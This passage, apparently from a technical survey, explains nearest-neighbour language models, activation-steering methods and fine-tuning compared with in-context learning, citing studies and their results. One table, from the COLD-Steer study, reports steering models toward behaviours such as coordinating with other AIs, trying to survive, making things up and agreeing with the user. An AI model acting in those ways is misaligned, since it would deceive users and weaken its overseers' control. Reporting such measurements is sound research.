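Another weakness appears when some labels are much more common than others. If nearly all the stored messages are about billing, a new message will probably have billing neighbours just because there are so many of them. Xu and colleagues fixed this by averaging the stored distributions for each label, so that each label had a single entry.

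### Better predictions without better reasoning

The drops in perplexity led some researchers to hope that a good store could make up for a weaker model. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2025) tested this in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, using three open models and 20 tasks. They built a 610-million-token store from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and a 200-million-token store from mathematics textbooks. For each model and store, they chose the settings that gave the lowest perplexity, with λ at 0.1 or 0.2, and used them for every task.

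Nine of the tasks were fairly simple classification, such as judging reviews or sorting news by topic. The other 11 required the model to do some reasoning or combine facts. The table shows scores without and with the general store. The averages are calculated from the individual results.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 10.63 → 9.74 | 9.70 → 9.32 | 9.72 → 9.29 |
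| Average of nine classification tasks | 71.3 → 72.0 | 73.4 → 73.5 | 73.1 → 72.8 |
| Average of 11 reasoning tasks | 41.2 → 40.5 | 47.4 → 46.7 | 47.2 → 46.9 |
| Harder school science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 41.8 → 38.3 | 44.9 → 43.9 | 46.4 → 46.2 |
| Questions that combine facts (HotpotQA) | 22.7 → 22.5 | 25.1 → 24.5 | 21.0 → 20.8 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 14.83 → 12.05 | 45.72 → 44.28 | 36.30 → 36.45 |
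| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 69.37 → 70.32 | 73.95 → 73.95 | 74.19 → 74.66 |

Perplexity improved for every model, but scores fell in 27 of the 33 reasoning comparisons. Most of the falls were small, but they were consistent enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0007). The gains on the classification tasks were also small, and Mistral's average went down slightly. Even with the mathematics store, Llama 2 scored 13.5% on the maths problems, below the 14.8% it got alone.

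Some of the improvement in perplexity also came from overlap between the store and the evaluation documents. When Geng and colleagues removed every evaluation document that shared a run of eight tokens with the store, Llama 2's improvement on Wikipedia text shrank from 0.89 to 0.18, and Mistral did slightly worse with the store than without it.

Geng and colleagues explain the failures by examining what the system retrieved. One question asked for an American actor who starred in the series *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in *Twin Peaks*. Without retrieval, the model correctly answered Don S. Davis. With retrieval, the neighbours all came from passages about *Stargate*, and the system switched to Michael Shanks, another actor in that series. Each lookup finds text that resembles the question so far, and no single stored passage connected the two series.

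Similar wording also misled the system. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, Llama correctly answered Tesco, but the blended answer was Asda. The store contained a passage in which "Asda" followed the words "Supermarket giant", and the embeddings didn't distinguish a supermarket giant from the largest supermarket. Names that were common in the store caused errors too, as did numbers from unrelated maths texts. In a counting problem with 11 musical instruments, the neighbours supplied such numbers and the answer changed from 11 to 10.

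A poor choice of λ could have caused the falls, so Geng and colleagues searched for the best value on labelled examples from six tasks. For three sets of review judgements, the best λ was between 0.09 and 0.22. For Natural Questions, HotpotQA and OpenbookQA (a set of science questions), it was zero or very close to it, which gives the neighbours little or no weight.

To test whether better retrieval would help, Geng and colleagues also built stores from each dataset's own training and test examples, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. Scores rose from 55.8% to 95.6% on OpenbookQA, from 23.6% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, and from 25.1% to 49.9% on HotpotQA. They concluded that retrieval errors can't explain all the failures, since the system still got about half the questions wrong on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

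The formula may explain much of this result. Perplexity in these tests fell to between 8 and 10, which means a typical probability of about 0.11 for each correct word. The formula gives roughly that value if the neighbours are almost certain of the right word, the model gives it almost no probability, and λ is 0.1, the value used for Llama 3 in the main experiments. A wrong word to which the model gives a probability of 0.3 would still rank above the right one. If this explanation is right, the test shows that a low λ stops the system from using the right answer, which is a different problem from being unable to reason.

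The evidence from ordinary stores is stronger, because the neighbours did harm even at a low λ. But it comes from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and larger ones might behave differently. The stores also held plain text, so the results are weaker evidence about labelled examples. A store of old customer messages would at least contain the right kind of answer, though it would work less well for a message that combined two problems no earlier customer had mentioned together.

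### Rare answers and large stores

Perplexity averages over all the words in a text, and most of those are common. In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 XL with a store of about 117 million tokens and found that common words account for the gains from blending. For words that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the neighbours on average gave the correct word less probability than the model did, so blending made these predictions worse. The gap was widest for words with fewer than 1,000 occurrences. Changing the number of neighbours or the temperature didn't fix the problem.

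This seems to contradict Khandelwal and colleagues, who suggested that a store helps most with rare patterns. They relied on individual examples, whereas Nishida and colleagues measured the average over a whole test set. The store usually contained the rare word, but the search often failed to find it, even when it returned more than a thousand neighbours. Entries for rare words were scattered among entries for other words, and the compression that makes a large store searchable distorted them more than entries for common words. The same problem could affect a reference set's entries for a team that handles only a few messages a year.

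Large stores also take up a lot of space and slow the model down. Cao and colleagues cite nearly 500 gigabytes for about 100 million words of Wikipedia, even with the smallest GPT-2, and in their tests the lookup made a model take 2.17 times as long. The company would hardly notice either problem, because its 5,000 messages, with 1,024 numbers each, take up about 20 megabytes.

For large stores, Cao and colleagues trained a small second model to imitate the neighbours' probabilities, then blended its output with the main model's using the same formula. Together, the two models took 1.28 times as long as the main model alone and averaged 69.79% on the nine tasks, 2.3 points more than the main model. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, did something similar with a simpler network, replacing a 40-terabyte store with 4 gigabytes of weights. On one set of web questions, accuracy rose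 from 29.28% to 37.45%. Both teams left out each passage's own entry when finding its neighbours, because otherwise the nearest neighbour would have been the passage itself, with its answer attached.

The main model stays frozen in these systems, but the stored examples have become weights in the second model. To correct a wrong label, the company would have to retrain that second model instead of editing one entry.

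Researchers still use the original lookup when they want to control exactly what is in the store. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) uses it to study whether a store helps models with the grammar of sentences that contain rare words. *kNNProxy* (2026) uses it to detect AI-written text by blending neighbours into a model's output, so that the model behaves more like the stronger one that may have written the text.

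## How can labelled examples shift the model's internal activations?

A system can also change the model's activations while it runs, rather than adding demonstrations to the prompt or blending neighbours into the output. It does this by adding a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the model towards a certain behaviour. As with blending, the examples take up no space in the prompt, but the system needs access to the model's internals.

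### The basic recipe

The standard method, which Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, use as their starting point, needs pairs of contrasting inputs. One input in each pair leads to the behaviour the designers want, and the other leads to behaviour they don't want. The system runs both through the model and records the activations at one layer. If pair i has the activations aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻, the steering vector for N pairs is

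v = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

The pairs differ in topic and wording, so averaging should cancel most of what is peculiar to each one and keep what they have in common. When a new question x arrives, the system adds the vector to the activation h(x) at the same layer:

h̃(x) = h(x) + α × v

The later layers then use the shifted activation. α controls the strength of the shift, and designers usually choose both α and the layer by trying several values.

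Suppose the company wants to stop its model from sending delivery complaints to the billing team. It takes two old delivery messages and runs each one twice, once followed by "delivery" and once by "billing". The activations here are invented and have only two numbers each:

| Stored message | With "delivery" | With "billing" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I paid for next-day delivery and the box still isn't here | (4, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, −2) |
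| My parcel has not arrived | (5, 2) | (4, 2) | (1, 0) |

The steering vector is the average difference, (2, −1). Suppose the message about the missing goods has the activation (2, 3), and the later layers use the first number as the score for "delivery" and the second as the score for "billing". Without steering, "billing" wins by 3 to 2. Steering with α = 0.5 changes the activation to (3, 2.5), so "delivery" wins.

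But the same vector moves messages that were already going to the right team. If a question about a refund has the activation (2.5, 3.5), steering changes it to (3.5, 3), and the system wrongly sends it to the delivery team. Changing α doesn't help, since any value above 1/3 corrects the first message but misroutes the second, because the vector moves every message by the same amount in the same direction.

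### Neighbours that choose the direction

Valentino and colleagues found a similar problem with logic. They asked models whether a conclusion follows from two statements, regardless of how plausible it sounds. For example, "all students read" and "some readers are professors" don't prove that some students are professors, but models often accept such arguments because the conclusion seems true.

The study used about 16,000 arguments, made by filling logical templates with different nouns, and tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion weights. The vector came from contrasting arguments that a model judged correctly with ones it misjudged because of their content. At the best strength tested, a fixed vector raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 58.2% to 73.6%. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, no strength was better than leaving the model unchanged. Gemma 2 9B became less sensitive to plausibility,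 but its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 83.3%.

The researchers noticed that pushing in one direction improved accuracy on valid arguments, while pushing in the other improved it on invalid ones. Their method, K-CAST, therefore looks up the k stored arguments whose activations have the highest cosine similarity with the new one. Each has the label +1 if it is valid and −1 if it isn't. If ŷ is the sign of the sum of these labels, the system uses

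h̃(x) = h(x) − ŷ × α × v

If two of the three neighbours are valid, the sum is 1 and the system subtracts the vector, but if two are invalid, it adds the vector. K-CAST raised accuracy by up to about 15 points and helped models that hadn't responded to a fixed vector.

However, the neighbours' vote already predicts whether the argument is valid, which is the question the model has to answer, so some of the gain may come from the vote and not from better reasoning by the model. Scoring the vote on its own, as the 2021 experiments with GPT-3 did for demonstrations, would show how much the model adds.

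The labelled arguments come from the training part of the dataset. But validity depends only on an argument's form, so two arguments from the same template always have the same label. Unless the split keeps each template in only one part, a test argument can have stored neighbours that differ from it only in their nouns. The researchers mention no check for this when they describe the dataset and method.

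Nearby stored examples can also set the strength of a shift. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a gate that can be added to other steering methods. The gate measures the distance from the prompt's activation to the k-th nearest stored example of undesired behaviour, so that a single odd example matters less. It uses this distance to calculate a fraction, g, once per prompt, and applies only that fraction of the shift throughout the answer.

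### A memory of vectors

K-CAST and the gate still rely on a single vector. *Dynamic Steering With Episodic Memory For Large Language Models* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2025) introduces DSEM, which stores a separate vector for every example and combines the ones that suit the current question. DSEM is meant for rewriting tasks, such as making an informal sentence formal. Each example's vector is the activation for the desired output minus the activation for the input, across all layers.

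The memory also contains the beginnings of each desired output. With the usual setting of four tokens, a 12-token sentence gives three entries: its first four tokens, its first eight and all 12. All three have the same vector attached. To rewrite a new sentence, the system first finds similar inputs, using cosine similarity and shared words. As the model writes, the system compares the text so far with the stored beginnings and averages the vectors of the closest matches. It repeats this every four tokens, so the shift can change partway through a sentence.

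The system then mixes this average with a global vector calculated from all the examples:

v = (1 − δ) × v_memory + δ × v_global

The weight δ depends on the distances d between the new input and its neighbours:

δ = (mean(d) − min(d)) / (max(d) − min(d))

Distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 give δ = (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.6 − 0.1) = 0.4, so 60% of the shift comes from the memory. The researchers treat δ as a measure of uncertainty, but it reflects only how the distances are spread out. Distances of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0 also give 0.4, even though each neighbour is 0.4 farther away.

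Do and colleagues compared DSEM with the global vector alone, which comes from an earlier method called ICV. The table shows results with 100 examples, given as the percentage of outputs that automatic classifiers rated as formal or toxic.

| Model | Formal: no steering | Formal: global vector | Formal: DSEM | Toxic: no steering | Toxic: global vector | Toxic: DSEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
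| Llama 2 7B | 39.8 | 69.4 | 85.0 | 39.0 | 18.4 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.7 | 85.4 | 97.8 | 44.3 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 4.7 | 55.2 | 64.4 | 89.1 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.7 | 94.0 | 96.6 | 31.3 | 11.7 | 9.7 |

DSEM did better in every row, but the toxicity scores need careful interpretation. With the global vector, Gemma often repeated words such as "to" over and over, and a classifier counts such text as harmless. DSEM's outputs had far fewer repetitions.

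With ten examples, Llama 2 wrote formally 50.3% of the time with the global vector, 63.8% with the memory alone and 66.0% with both. The memory clearly accounts for most of the gain, though perhaps not because it finds the right neighbours, since averaging five neighbours would use half the memory each time.

Do and colleagues chose their examples at random, but they don't say which part of each dataset the examples came from, and they report no check for overlap with the test questions. This matters most for TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, because the dataset is small. It has only about 800 questions, and they used 100 examples and tested on 700 questions. Another language model judged DSEM's answers better than the global vector's in 55% to 88% of comparisons.

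If the test input is already in the memory, DSEM sets δ to zero and takes the whole shift from the memory. The memory contains a vector calculated from that input's correct output.

### Neighbours used only to build the vector

Steering can use retrieval without making the shift depend on the question being answered. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) tried to make small models reason in steps before answering. Each of their contrasting prompts contains solved examples followed by a question. In one version the examples include reasoning written by GPT-4o, and in the other they give only the answers. For the examples, the researchers use the training questions most similar to the one at the end of the prompt.

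They average the differences over many pairs, as in the basic recipe, but apply the result to a different part of the model. A language model keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token it has read. The keys determine how much weight each earlier token gets when the model writes the next one, and the values supply the information. The system changes the keys K and values V of the prompt's last token once, before the answer begins:

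K* = K + c_K × S_K and V* = V + c_V × S_V

Here S_K and S_V are the average differences, and c_K and c_V set the strengths. Every test question gets the same shift.

Belitsky and colleagues tested six models with 360 million to 8 billion weights on four sets of science, maths and common-sense questions. When the models always chose the most probable word, steering raised accuracy in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and question set. The largest gain was on school science questions, where Llama 3.2 3B rose from 74.3% to 79.3%. But adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt did about as well, and steering beat it in only 13 of the 24 combinations. When the models picked words at random according to their probabilities, steering helped in 14 combinations, including only one of the six on maths.

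The shift made the models reason at greater length. Llama 3.2 3B's answers grew from 160 to 285 tokens on average. The shift raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on part of a harder maths benchmark from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the step-by-step instruction lowered it to 62.7%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the shift and the instruction each raised the score from 40.4% to 45.0%.

For the four main datasets, the vectors come from the training parts and the scores from the test parts. The researchers gave each test question an identifier based on its exact text. These identifiers could have revealed identical copies in the training parts, but the researchers describe using them only to track questions across experiments. They report no search for reworded copies.

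### Imitating a training step

*COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) uses the labelled examples to estimate how fine-tuning would change the model's activations, whereas the basic recipe only subtracts one activation from another. A single fine-tuning step would move the weights θ to θ − ηg, where η is the step size and g is the gradient averaged over the labelled examples. The gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's error fastest, so the step moves the opposite way. COLD-Steer estimates how this step would change the activation for a new question, then adds that change to the activation without updating the weights.

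The more successful version runs the question through the model twice, once with the original weights and once with weights moved by a tiny amount ε. If Z(x; θ) is the activation for question x, the shift is

ΔZ(x) = −(η/ε) × [Z(x; θ + εg) − Z(x; θ)]

For example, suppose a model has one weight, w = 1, and its activation is w × x. The labelled example has x = 1 and should give an activation of 3, so the error is (w − 3)² and its gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. With η = 0.1, a training step would change w to 1.4, which would raise the activation for a new question with x = 2 from 2 to 2.8. COLD-Steer gets the same shift of 0.8 by running the question a second time with a slightly altered weight. With ε = 0.001, that weight is 0.996 and the activation is 1.992, a change of −0.008, which is then multiplied by −η/ε = −100. The shift depends on the question, so x = 5 would give a shift of 2. The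 model isn't strictly frozen during the second run, but it produces the answer using its original weights, with the shift added to the activation.

A simpler version averages the gradients with respect to the activations and adds that same average to the activations for every question. Sharma and Trivedi show that the basic recipe is a special case of this version.

They tested both versions on two-option questions in which one option shows a target behaviour. "Accuracy" here is how often the model picks that option, even when the behaviour is undesirable, such as making things up. The table shows results for the question-dependent version with 50 pairs of examples.

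| Target behaviour | Llama 2 7B Chat: no steering | Basic recipe | COLD-Steer | Qwen 2.5 7B: no steering | Basic recipe | COLD-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 28% | 52% | 90% | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| Accepting correction | 62% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 48% | 98% |
| Making things up | 70% | 86% | 96% | 32% | 36% | 94% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 76% | 76% | 60% | 56% | 66% | 94% |
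| Refusing requests | 62% | 74% | 98% | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Trying to survive | 58% | 54% | 72% | 38% | 40% | 76% |
| Agreeing with the user | 80% | 80% | 86% | 90% | 92% | 94% |

Every score is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 test questions per behaviour and a standard error of up to 7 points. Many of the gains are much larger than that, but they shrank when the models wrote their own answers instead of picking an option. With COLD-Steer, Llama 2 picked the refusal option 98% of the time, up from 62%. A language model rated Llama 2's written answers 4.92 out of 10 for refusal with COLD-Steer and 4.88 without steering.

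The question-dependent version also failed to match the survey opinions of different groups. On total variation distance, one of the two measures, it moved the model's answers farther from the real distribution for all eight groups. The simpler version did better than no steering on both measures. The researchers don't know why, though they suggest that ε may be too large for this task. For the behaviour tests, they drew examples from the training split, chose settings on validation data and scored the models on the test split. They describe no check for near-duplicates.

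### Shifting the output scores instead

Li and Wang (2026), in *DeCoVec*, also subtract one result from another, but their method acts on the model's outputs and leaves its activations alone. It uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next word before converting them into probabilities. At each word, the system calculates the logits for a prompt with demonstrations and for one without, and adds the difference to the logits from an ordinary prompt with demonstrations:

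z = z_demo + λ × (z_steer − z_none)

Here z_demo and z_steer come from prompts with demonstrations, which may differ between the two, and z_none comes from the prompt without demonstrations. Suppose the correct answer is "delivery", and the model scores "delivery" 1.0 and "billing" 2.0 without demonstrations, and 1.6 and 1.9 with them. The demonstrations narrow the gap, but "billing" still scores higher. If both prompts with demonstrations give the same scores and λ is 1, the new scores are 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 for "delivery" and 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8 for "billing", so the model's answer changes to "delivery". The method amplifies whatever effect the demonstrations had. It requires access to the logits, but not to the activations.

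Li and Wang tested seven models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights on TruthfulQA and two sets of maths problems, MATH-500 and AQUA-RAT. In nearly every set-up, the average gain over using the same demonstrations normally was between 0.6 and 5.5 points, though Yi-6B lost 0.4 points on maths with one random selection of examples.

Some of DeCoVec's larger gains may reflect a weak starting point. On MATH-500, DeCoVec raised Qwen2 7B's score from 43.4% to 50.0% with examples retrieved by an embedding model. Reversing the order of those examples gave 49.2% without DeCoVec, and adding DeCoVec then lowered the score to 48.8%.

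Li and Wang took 100 random labelled examples each from TruthfulQA and MATH-500 and tested on other questions from the same benchmark (690 for TruthfulQA and 256 for MATH-500). For AQUA-RAT, they took 100 examples from the validation split and used 254 test questions. They also used the maths examples to choose λ. This keeps identical entries from appearing in both the labelled examples and the test questions, but two questions from one benchmark can still be near-duplicates, and they mention no check for these.

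### How reliable is steering?

Most of these results come from a few models, and a method that works on one model may not work on another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three earlier methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Two of the methods compress demonstrations into a vector. A function vector is the sum of the average activations of a few selected parts of the model, and the system adds it to the activations at one layer. A task vector is the activation from a prompt with demonstrations, and it replaces the activation for a new question.

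The tasks were simple, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital, and the researchers applied the vectors to new prompts. They searched all the layers for the best place to apply each vector. Even so, the results varied widely between models, and many models didn't improve or got worse.

The third method, DoLa, compares the model's scores at different layers instead of building a vector from labelled examples. Its original tests covered only the first Llama models. On TruthfulQA, Da Silva and colleagues confirmed a gain for Llama 7B, from 26% to 32%. Of nine other models, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse, even with the best settings the researchers found for each.

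Results can also vary from one question to the next. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which vectors helped on average but had no effect or did harm on some inputs. Some behaviours hardly responded. Vectors often worked less well when the prompt differed from those used to build them, and strong shifts made the text worse. The company's vector could therefore stop working after someone rewrites the instructions in the prompt.

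K-CAST is a partial answer to this, because it improved models that a fixed vector couldn't. Belitsky and colleagues offer another answer, arguing that ordinary steering is unstable because it repeats the shift at every new word, so small errors build up. Their method changes the stored keys and values only once. When they tested it with Llama 3.2 1B on science questions, varying the strength changed accuracy by only a few points. However, the best score in those tests was 56.4%, and the model got 53.7% on the full test without steering, so the method may be stable partly because it has little effect. Neither method's tests covered anywhere near 36 models.

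## How does this differ from fine-tuning, and when does each work better?

The company could also use its labelled messages to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning trains the model further and changes its weights, while a reference set leaves them unchanged.

### One labelled example, used in two ways

Take the stored message "I paid for next-day delivery and the box still isn't here", with the label "delivery". Fine-tuning on it works like the model's original training. A program changes the weights θ slightly to make the correct label y more probable after the message x:

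θ_new = θ + η × ∇ log p(y | x; θ)

Here η is again the step size, and ∇ log p is the gradient of log p.

With a reference set, nothing happens to the example until a question x_q arrives. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) gives the lookup in two lines, where s is the similarity score:

C = the K stored examples with the highest s(x_q, xᵢ)

answer = the label y with the highest p(y | C, x_q; θ)

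The weights θ are the same before and after.

A model with just two weights, w, is enough to show what the training step does. Scale each message's embedding to length 1, and let the model's score be the dot product of w with the embedding. The probability of "delivery" is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and "billing" gets the rest. For this model, the step on a delivery message is

w_new = w + η × (1 − p) × x

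The stored message has the embedding (0.385, 0.923). If w starts at (−1, 0), the message gets a probability of 0.405, and the step with η = 2 changes w to about (−0.54, 1.10).

| Message | Correct team | Probability of "delivery" before | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| I paid for next-day delivery and the box still isn't here | delivery | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| You took my money three weeks ago and nothing has come | delivery | 0.35 | 0.63 |
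| When will my refund reach my bank? | billing | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The model now sends the message about the missing goods to the right team, although it never trained on that message. But it now also nearly sends the refund question to the delivery team. Training on some billing messages too would move the weights back, so real fine-tuning uses a mixture of examples. Even so, the weight update from each example affects every later answer.

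A stored example affects an answer only if the system retrieves it. In a set of a few thousand messages, a question about a forgotten password would have closer neighbours than a message about a late parcel, so the parcel message would not affect the model's answer.

### Corrections, costs and side effects

If the company finds that it mislabelled a message in a reference set, it can edit or delete the entry, and the next lookup will use the updated set. A fine-tuned model has no entry to edit, and subtracting the example's weight change doesn't undo its effect, because training calculated all the later steps from weights that the example had already altered. The sure way to remove the effect is to retrain the original model without the example.

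A reference set also makes it easier to trace an answer to the examples used to produce it. The system can record which neighbours it retrieved, and staff can delete one and rerun the question to see whether the answer changes. In a fine-tuned model, every training example has affected the weights, so the same check requires another training run.

Fine-tuning takes more computation at the start, while demonstrations add computation to every question because the model has to read them each time. In *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026), a study of text classification with few examples, two fine-tuning methods took several seconds for each split of the data. Putting examples in the prompt took 48.9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation or margin of 40.0. For a system that answers millions of questions, the extra reading may take far more computation than training.

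A prompt can hold only a limited number of examples, whereas fine-tuning can use any number. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) couldn't fit 32 examples from one dataset into the 2,048-token limit of Meta's OPT models. This limit matters less now, because current models accept much longer prompts and a lookup only has to fit the retrieved neighbours into the prompt.

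Side effects are a greater worry with fine-tuning. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) trained models on official clinical guidelines and tested them on five unrelated benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average score by 1.9 points in one set-up and 4.7 in another with more varied training data. LoRA, which uses less compute and trains only a small set of added weights, lowered scores further, even though an earlier study had found that it forgets less. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) traces this kind of disagreement to the size of the training steps. Its tests on GPT-2 reproduced the earlier finding when they used only the step size that was best for learning the new task. With smaller steps, ordinary fine-tuning could learn the new task better than LoRA and also forget less.

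A reference set can do harm too, as blending did on reasoning tasks, but switching it off brings back the original model.

Finally, fine-tuning requires access to the weights, which people who use a model through a company's service usually don't have, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but Mosbach and colleagues left GPT-3 out of their study because they couldn't tell what method its fine-tuning service used. Users without access to the weights can still put demonstrations in the prompt.

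### Which gives better answers?

Early comparisons with fine-tuning often used a different model for each method. Mosbach and colleagues describe one that compared GPT-3, given labelled examples in its prompt, with a fine-tuned model 500 times smaller. GPT-3 did better on unfamiliar kinds of questions, but that could have been because of its size.

To remove this problem, Mosbach and colleagues tested both methods on the same OPT models, which had 125 million to 30 billion weights, and used the same number of labelled examples. In the main tests, each model got 16 labelled sentence pairs and had to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first. The researchers repeated this with ten random selections of examples. On new pairs from the same datasets, the two methods did about equally well.

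A further test used HANS, a set of trick questions in which two sentences share many words but one may not follow from the other. With examples from a dataset called RTE, fine-tuning beat demonstrations by 12 points for models with 6.7 billion weights and by 11 points at 13 billion. At 30 billion, demonstrations led by 2 points. With examples from a second dataset, MNLI, fine-tuning led by 9 points at 6.7 billion and 8 points at 13 billion, and the methods tied at 30 billion.

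Each method had 16 training examples, but fine-tuning also benefited from other labels. A model's accuracy changes during training, and the researchers used labelled evaluation data to decide which version to keep. For some results, they kept the version that did best on the trick questions themselves. They acknowledged that this was unrealistic and showed that 50 labelled trick questions would be enough to pick a good version, but that is about three times the number of labels used for training.

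Later work suggests that which method works better depends heavily on the number of examples. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on 23 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. They set aside 100 questions per task for testing and gave both methods the same examples from the rest. They also combined the methods by fine-tuning the model on prompts that contained demonstrations and keeping demonstrations in the prompt at test time.

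| Method | 2B, 30 examples | 9B, 30 examples | 27B, 30 examples | 2B, about 150 | 9B, about 150 | 27B, about 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 27.3% | 52.8% | 62.6% | 50.7% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Demonstrations | 37.2% | 57.1% | 64.6% | 37.6% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| Both | 55.3% | 68.7% | 72.3% | 67.5% | 78.7% | 81.8% |

Demonstrations worked better than fine-tuning with 30 examples, but fine-tuning worked better with about 150. The extra examples hardly changed the scores with demonstrations. Combining the two methods gave the best score in every column.

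This comparison handled the labels more carefully. Bornschein and colleagues chose the training settings by having the model predict each training example before learning from it, which required no extra labelled data. They tried between 1 and 100 demonstrations per prompt and reported the best score, so if the comparison favoured either method, it was probably prompting with demonstrations.

The gap was widest on an artificial task, where the model read 20 zeros and ones and had to say after each digit whether the count so far was even or odd. The largest Gemma model got less than 2% of the sequences right with 300 demonstrations. Fine-tuning on about 100 examples brought it to 100%. But fine-tuning made translation into English from languages with little training data slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the models already had this skill and that changing the weights damaged it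 a little.

*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* shows a similar crossover with far fewer examples. Demonstrations beat the two fine-tuning methods mainly when there were three or fewer examples per class. Three isn't a general threshold, because the result covers only one 3-billion-parameter model given demonstrations, on two datasets of questions and news articles.

The newest controlled study, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026), removes some of the usual complications by using invented languages. It generated strings of symbols from artificial grammars that no model could have learned in training. It gave the same strings to both methods and tested 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. A model passed a comparison if it found a new grammatical string more probable than an ungrammatical one that differed by a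 single edit. The score, AUC, is the share of such comparisons the model gets right across randomly paired strings, so 0.5 is guessing.

With 512 or more examples, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Results from demonstrations varied much more, with average scores for up to 32 examples ranging from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen models. Changing the symbols without changing the grammar also affected demonstrations more than fine-tuning, and results were worst with rare symbols. But when the grammar rules changed after the models had learned the language, the two methods did about equally well, and both worked only for the smallest change.

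### Why the studies disagree

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. In its experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash generally did better with the training data in its prompt than after fine-tuning on the same data.

One test used 3,600 short descriptions of invented celebrities. If the training data describes Daphne Barrington as the director of a certain film, the model should also be able to name her when asked who directed it. With all the data in the prompt, Gemini answered nearly every such question correctly. After fine-tuning, it answered almost none correctly, because it tended to give names it had been trained to predict.

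In another test, the researchers invented 110 categories with nonsense names and wrote 2,200 articles about them. Putting the articles in the prompt helped with reversed statements and with conclusions that required two facts. It hardly helped when the articles gave only one fact about a category. Fine-tuning also did better than chance on the reversed statements here, perhaps because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer.

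For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the fine-tuning documents in the prompt, because the model handled longer prompts poorly. This makes prompting's advantage more impressive, though the documents repeated some facts, so the prompt may have left out a smaller share of the facts than of the documents.

Much of the disagreement comes from the tests measuring different things. Gemini had to draw new conclusions from facts, while most of the Gemma and OPT tests only required more answers of the same kind as the examples. A message sorter mainly needs to do the latter. If the company instead wanted a model to combine facts from several product manuals, the Gemini results would be more relevant.

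The gap between fine-tuning and prompting in Lampinen and colleagues' study also depended on how the training data presented the facts. They had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions from the original data, then fine-tuned on this text as well. This brought fine-tuning close to the prompt's score on the celebrity test, and above it on several other tests. The extra text contained no new facts, but producing it took more computation.

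Ghosh and colleagues found other reasons for conflicting results in earlier work, including different model sizes, unequal numbers of examples and fine-tuning that stopped after a single pass through the data. The dataset also matters. When they repeated Mosbach and colleagues' test with MNLI, fine-tuning again did better on the unfamiliar questions, but the methods tied on the invented languages. They suspect that some models had already been trained on parts of MNLI.

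None of these four studies chose demonstrations by their similarity to the question, so they provide little evidence about how a good lookup compares with fine-tuning. *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (2022) did choose them this way, from a small set of carefully selected labelled examples, and beat fine-tuning on three tasks. But it used different models for the two methods, including the 175-billion-parameter OPT for demonstrations, so model size may again explain some of the difference.

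The combined method that did so well with Gemma also depends on how the prompt examples are chosen during training. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested it with four models on translation and on turning questions into formal queries. Models trained with random examples in their prompts made little use of similar ones later. Models trained with similar examples did worse on questions that had no similar examples to retrieve, and were more likely to copy labels from the prompt. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples during training largely fixed both problems.

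### Training on the neighbours of each question

A system can also retrieve neighbours and then train on them. Hardt and Sun (2024), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, did this with the Pile, a collection of 210 million pieces of text. For each test text, their system finds up to 50 neighbours, n₁ to n₅₀, starting with the closest. It takes a training step on each one in turn:

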